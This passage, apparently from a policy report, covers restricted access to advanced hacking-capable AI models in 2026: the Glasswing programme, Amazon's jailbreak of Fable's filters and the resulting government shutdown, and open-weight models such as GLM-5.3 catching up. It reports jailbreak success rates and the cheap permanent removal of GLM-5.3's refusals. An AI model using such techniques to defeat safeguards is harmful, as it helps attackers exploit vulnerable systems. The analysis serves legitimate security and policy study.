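The public was lucky that these were the people who got in. Anthropic had a short list of customers and good reason to watch them closely, yet for two weeks it either failed to notice the group or failed to stop it. But neither account mentions that the weights were stolen, so Anthropic could still shut the intruders out once it found them.

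David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because the partners were large companies and thousands of people probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but this was a guess. His point about numbers is harder to dismiss, because every organisation that joins such a programme can repair more software but also brings in more employees and contractors who might misuse their access or lose control of it.

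Also on 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, did not have Mythos Preview, although some other government agencies did. A programme meant for defenders had left out the country's main civilian cyber defence agency while a chat group was using the model to make websites. Anthropic may not have been entirely responsible for this. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced CISA's weak position to President Trump, who associated the agency with an official's claim that the 2020 election was the most secure ever held. CISA got access in June, but Defense One (2026) reported that it lacked clear guidance on what to do with the model.

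### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it could not yet fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk, so outsiders can't tell how many of the vulnerabilities remain unfixed.

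The data are better for open-source software, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a running count. When the model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who then have to write a fix, or patch. Anthropic sends some reports directly to maintainers without this check. The table compares the figures for 22 May, which a member of a security mailing list copied at the time (Openwall, 2026), with the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The figures cover flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

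| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Seven months after the launch, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch. Many more had not been reported. Claude models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 per cent of those to be real, but Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws, partly because it and the firms lacked the capacity to do more.

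The true number of repairs is probably higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and had hardly had time to patch the most recently reported ones. But a patch protects users only once they install it. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

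There is some outside evidence that the discoveries are real. An early search of public records by the security company VulnCheck found only 40 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, and just one explicitly to Glasswing. By November the dashboard listed 230 entries in the same catalogue. The research group Epoch AI examined flaws disclosed by 21 well-known companies and software projects, and judged that easier discovery had almost certainly contributed to a recent spike in serious ones.

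Withholding Mythos Preview could allow more time to patch vulnerabilities, but it could not provide the people needed to do the work. That time is limited. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and those models will be able to find any vulnerabilities that are still unpatched.

### One model, two products

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that some came from industries, such as power, water, health care and communications, that had few members in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the European Union's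 cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

A week later, Anthropic began to sell a Mythos-class model to the public. It launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. When a Fable customer asks about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, a classifier passes the request to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the customer sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 does not have the cybersecurity filters. For both products, Anthropic also began to keep all business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

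Under this arrangement, members of the public who pay for Fable use the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted experts, but through filters. Keeping the dangerous abilities away from criminals therefore depends on how well the filters work, as well as on who gets into the programme.

Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about those filters quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. On 9 June it called its new safeguards robust enough for a general release. The two statements are easier to reconcile given what Fable refuses, though a cynic would say that Anthropic wanted to start selling. Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were precise as well as strong, so that honest security work could continue, but Fable's filters are imprecise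 and block a lot of honest work along with the attacks. The company was releasing the model's other abilities while withholding its hacking abilities from most customers.

Early tests of the filters were encouraging but inconclusive. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

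The arrangement is still in place as of November 2026. The public version is Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 is the same model without some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access through verification programmes.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. The government's relations with Anthropic were already poor. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the firm, denied having such ties.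 Officials threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though a source close to Anthropic said that it had cut the firm off without needing a threat.

Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

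At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. it received a formal directive requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would therefore switch both models off for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known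 use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic considered the order unjustified and later published tests to support its view. Amazon's technique had led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the weak Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had simply asked what defenders normally ask an AI model.

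The administration disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

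What Amazon's researchers extracted from Fable may have been harmless, but they had got past a filter on a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for the public. Officials could reasonably ask what else might get through. Anthropic says that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and that the technique unlocked only requests within this margin. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings is the more convincing one. However, Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, and the government has not set out its own evidence in any detail. The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they suspected this.

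### How Anthropic got its models back

Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also interrupts ordinary programmers more often when they are writing and correcting code. Beyond this, Anthropic promised to:

- give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, for testing before release
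- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research

Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Without an agreed scale, the company and the government had argued about whether the discovery was trivial or an emergency.

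On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations (around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In his letter lifting the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company fell short or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

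The same model came back behind a slightly stricter filter. Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Most of its concessions were about how much the government would see and how early. Other companies were under pressure too. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and postponed the full launch.

### The power to switch a model off

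A closed provider can withdraw a dangerous model, and June 2026 is the clearest demonstration of this. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide less than five hours after the directive arrived. If Amazon had found a way to make Fable break into power grids, that speed might have mattered a great deal. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Joshua Saxe saw as the real emergency, came out the day after the directive, and nobody could recall it in the same way.

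The withdrawal also showed that customers of a closed model can lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to them. European politicians drew that lesson at once. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable when it disappeared.

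The withdrawal probably did modest damage, because few people can have come to depend on a product after three days on sale, and Opus 4.8 was still available. A similar order could do much more harm if it applied to a model that hospitals had relied on for a year. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that some businesses' software adopts the latest model automatically, so a withdrawal can interrupt systems whose owners never decided to use that model. The firm advised companies to find out which of their tools depended on which models before another withdrawal.

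Defenders also lost access. The order covered Mythos 5, the version for people who protect important software, and did not distinguish between them and other users. Partners outside the United States waited longest, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access when the controls ended. In the meantime, they still had flaws to repair, while hackers using other models could carry on as before.

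Anthropic had to disconnect Americans as well as foreigners because it could not tell them apart. It also could not have singled out doctors or security engineers among Fable's customers. Checking identities would let it cut off some users and keep others, but it would require asking hundreds of millions of people to prove who they are.

A country can protect itself from such decisions by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, but then no outside authority could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

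It is doubtful that the US government had the legal power to issue the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because the export rules it relied on were not written for AI services that the public uses over the internet. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. The following month, there was a wider dispute, and an open letter, about who should have this power over AI.

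### Who chooses the defenders?

Ten days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written with David Lie, on his blog, Schneier on Security. They described the project as in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, and thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. But they objected that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that if it missed something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in that choice.

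Schneier and Lie also worried about what the chosen partners would overlook. AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux operating system, and the chosen partners were the makers of that software. The code inside medical devices, factory controls and regional banks is less familiar to the model. A defender without specialist knowledge of these systems may get little out of Mythos, while an attacker with it may get a lot. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academics and specialists in these fields, but did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

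They also complained that the public could not judge Anthropic's claims, because the company had published Mythos's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. A flaw is easier to find after someone else has described it, so Aisle's result does not show that those models would have found the flaws unaided. But if they come close to doing so, withholding Mythos protected people less than it seemed to.

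Anthropic has since met some of these criticisms. It now publishes how many of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The June expansion brought in utilities and health care. In August, Anthropic began to let organisations benefit from Mythos without prompting it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Customers can't ask these products for an attack, so suppliers have less need to vet every buyer. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, and any security team can apply.

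These changes help smaller organisations but do less to settle who should decide on access. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though for Glasswing it now does so together with the US government, which approved the list of 111 and objected to at least one later addition. That gives an elected government some say, which Schneier and Lie might welcome, but it gives none to a hospital in Seoul or Lyon. Schneier and Lie had also called for independent audits and for companies to be required to publish overall performance figures. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for the project, but as of its October announcement it was still running the access programme itself.

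### Caution, marketing or a shortage of computers?

Some people doubted that safety was the real reason for holding Mythos back. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of it "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had itself restricted a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and withholding a product as too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of free publicity. Giving the world's largest technology companies free use of a model before charging them is also a good way to win customers.

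The capabilities were still real. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and Mozilla made 271 repairs as a result of its trial. Willison's view therefore holds up well: the publicity was useful to Anthropic, and the danger was serious enough to justify some delay.

Anthropic may also have been short of computing capacity. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Even at the lower price, Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep it there. Anthropic struggled to serve the cheaper model in June, so it could hardly have served the expensive one to everybody in April. It is therefore hard to tell how much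 of the two-month wait was for better safeguards and how much was for a model that Anthropic had the capacity to serve.

A shortage of computers would explain why Anthropic limited the number of Mythos Preview users, but it is a weaker explanation of who got access. Anthropic could have rationed the model by price, as companies usually do with scarce products, but it gave credits to unpaid software maintainers. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic filtered out the hacking when it released a cheaper model to the public.

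## GLM and Kimi: how soon open-weight models catch up

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview, but it could not stop another company from building a model that was as good at hacking and releasing its weights. Attackers could then use that model without a stolen key or a contact at one of Anthropic's contractors. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, therefore limits how long a single developer can protect the public by keeping its model closed. In 2026 the companies closest behind included China's Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad.

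### The British measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI identified closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. By difficulty, 18 tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6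 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

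AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range mostly reflects how one model, GLM-5.2, did on different tests. It was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

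The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for using a weaker model.

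AISI listed several limits to its study:

- The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and a model paid no penalty for setting off an alarm.
- AISI had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.
- When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.
- AISI did not tune the open models to get the best out of them, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
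- The results cover hacking only, and say nothing about biology, for example.

AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Why the lag depends on the task

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months.

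The gap between the models varies widely from test to test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5, but that test is too easy to show how far apart they are. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private, so no developer can have trained a model on them. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of this kind.

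The hardest hacking test in these studies is ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent, although GLM-5.2 came out two months later. Closed models had improved so much in April that an open model could be only a few months behind and still be far less capable.

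Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20. Because the score gives credit for partial progress, it makes Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it would be for a criminal who needs a working attack.

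On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Models that look almost equal on short tasks can perform very differently on a long attack because small weaknesses add up. If a model had to get all 32 steps right in a row, it would finish about 72 per cent of the time if it succeeded at 99 per cent of steps, and about 19 per cent of the time if it succeeded at 95 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

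An average also understates what an attacker can do by running a model repeatedly, since the attacker may need only one run to succeed. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

These evaluations also compared the open models with closed models whose filters the testers had switched off. This is the right way to measure ability, but most customers get only the filtered versions. An attacker may therefore prefer an open model to the public version of a better closed one, even if the open model is several months behind.

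### Did an open model match Mythos Preview on time?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models were 4 to 7 months behind, an open equivalent should have appeared between early August and early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights on 25 August.

Z.ai's own results, on the download page *GLM-5.3*, compare GLM-5.3 with closed models newer than Mythos Preview, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with Mythos Preview itself. That comparison has to rely on CAISI's July figures and Anthropic's tests, which *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises along with a September CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3.

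| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of milestones reached | 54.4% (Z.ai) or 61.1% (CAISI, September) | 57.2% (CAISI, July) |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| 100 tasks that involve taking control of open-source programs (Anthropic) | 4% | 6% |

The two models are close on all three measures, and the differences in Anthropic's tests are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on the open-source tasks, so GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that its predecessor lacked. The comparison in the first row is less reliable because the testers used different methods. Z.ai counted the best results from three attempts, as did CAISI in its September assessment. If CAISI's July figure for Mythos Preview was an average of single attempts, it would be higher under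 the later method.

GLM-5.3 did less well against the newer closed models. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while Fable 5 scored 78 per cent. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 15 per cent of 869 tasks within six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 per cent. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for how fast each model produces text, so it is not six hours of real time.

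GLM-5.3 came out ahead only on CyberGym, which tests how well models can find known flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent, against 83.8 for Fable 5. But all the models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77 and 85 per cent, so CyberGym hardly distinguishes them. The test also differs considerably from finding new flaws in practice. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that of the 759 crashes the benchmark's creators collected, only 9 turned out on manual inspection to be previously unknown vulnerabilities.

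There is less evidence about long attacks, where open models had been furthest behind. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Mythos Preview had finished both of the British institute's simulated attacks in the spring, and Irregular's test does not show whether GLM-5.3 could do the same.

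Overall estimates disagree on how far GLM-5.3 lags in hacking. Vonk reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models. Counting back from August, that is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. That is January or February, well before Mythos Preview.

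The prediction held for building attacks from known flaws, and GLM-5.3 arrived near the early end of the range. The prediction remains unproven for carrying out a whole attack. GLM-5.3 was still the strongest open model Irregular had tested when the firm published its results at the end of October. Matching Fable is a harder target, but Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected the company to have an open model that rivals it before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

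### Z.ai's eleven-day delay

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as dangerous too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's language resembled Anthropic's for Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before.

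Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that their trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

The weights came out three days early, so the delay lasted 11 days. That may be enough time to test a model, but it is very little time to repair 2,436 flaws. Z.ai had also announced its planned release date at the start, whereas OpenAI could look at what happened after each partial release of GPT-2 before deciding on the next. Z.ai might have changed its plans if the tests had gone badly, but announcing a date had made that harder.

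Z.ai said that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These protections would not bind people who downloaded the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how they changed or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these "temporary guardrails" with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

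Z.ai argued that it should publish anyway because defenders need open models too. It offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. It could also cite Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

*GLM-5.3* reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in two months. Other organisations with enough money and skill could also have trained GLM-5.2 further, because they already had the weights. Testing an open-weight model before release therefore can't establish how dangerous it may become.

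### Anthropic's warning and the replies

Anthropic published its own study of the model on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the models Anthropic had wanted to give defenders time to prepare for "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to catch up.

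Besides the tests in the table, the researchers tried GLM-5.3 on real software. Vonk describes how one researcher had the model work on a popular browser for a day, while spending less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. In another session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human work. At Z.ai's prices, the computing would have cost $20.40.

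Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Simple techniques got past its refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and none of them worked on Claude. This comparison is only partly fair to Z.ai. The most effective technique requires the weights, so nobody could use it on Claude through Anthropic's service, and it would probably have defeated most other open-weight models. But the technique that worked 64 per cent of the time needed no special access, and Claude resisted it, so Z.ai could have given GLM-5.3 better safeguards without closing the model.

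According to Vonk, Anthropic also permanently removed the refusals with about $4,400 worth of computing, and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

Vonk, who usually argues for running AI models on one's own machines, accepted most of the findings but distrusted the conclusion that some readers would draw. Anthropic sells closed access, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends with a call for governments to test the model's successors. The concern may be sincere and still suit the company, which is a good reason to prefer CAISI's figures where they exist. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put more emphasis on the remaining gap. In its ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent and the best American model scored 100.

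The study revived a broader argument about open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasted Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to produce more open models, with the more cautious Amodei. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a massive concentration of power. Her argument is compatible with Anthropic's measurements, since open models could be worth having for that reason and still make hacking easier. Tests of hacking ability can't show which consideration matters more.

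They also don't show how much harm attackers will do. In June, researchers told Axios that many of the AI-written attacks they had seen in use were not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, but anyone can rent that. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Attackers are clearly interested in such tools, but this attack happened before they could download GLM-5.3.

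### What defenders do with the months

One reading of these events is that Anthropic's restriction worked. Defenders had a model of this kind for four and a half months before anyone could download something close to it, and they fixed software flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. The other reading is that closure only postponed the problem, and that the effort should go into defences that will still work when everybody has such a model.

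AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. To benefit from it, defenders must find a flaw, report it, write a patch and get users to install it before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw. Fasano and colleagues' evidence for the head start is the number of flaws that Glasswing partners found, which covers only the first step.

The record on repairs is much weaker. Even by November, only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a known patch. Some repairs may have gone unannounced, but most of those flaws were probably still there when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, ending the head start. Mozilla and other companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster.

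How much a few months' delay helps therefore depends on who is defending. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates can do a lot in that time. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not get through the reports in time, and a hospital may not install the patch.

Patches also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives models the patch for this reason, and the $20.40 attack on Chrome began from a flaw that was already public. An open model can now turn a known flaw into an attack within hours, so a user who takes a month to install updates is exposed even if the developer fixed the software long before. Faster updates will help that user much more than keeping the next model closed.

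If open models stay four months behind, defenders get another four months with each new generation of closed models, and attackers always work with somewhat older tools. The second reading therefore goes too far if it treats the delay as a one-time benefit. The advantage lasts, provided that closed developers promptly share their models with defenders. A developer that kept a powerful model entirely to itself would delay attackers without giving anyone else a chance to prepare.

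The advantage also depends on the lag not shrinking further, and AISI does not know whether it will shrink. Closed developers may be shortening it by selling access to their models, since competitors can train their own models on those models' answers. Anthropic has accused Zhipu of doing this to copy Claude's hacking abilities, though it is unclear how much that contributed to GLM-5.3.

To better test whether restricting Mythos Preview was worthwhile, researchers could start with the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find or exploit. They could count how many of these flaws defenders repaired between April and August, how many of those repairs depended on Mythos Preview, and how many users had installed them by 25 August. The Glasswing figures are not enough for this test because they measure patches rather than protected users and don't show which flaws an open model could have found. On present evidence,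 the delay was worthwhile for large software companies and their customers. For the volunteers and small organisations that were already behind on repairs, more people to write and install patches would probably have helped more than a few more months of secrecy.

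## OpenAI's gpt-oss: can open weights be made safe enough?

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that did not bind anyone who downloaded it. If developers could make weights safe to publish, keeping a model closed would be only one of several ways to prevent misuse. People could also have the benefits of open models, such as running them privately on their own machines. In August 2025, OpenAI faced the question of whether this was possible when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put downloads of the larger model at more than 3 million a month.

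### Testing the model as an attacker would

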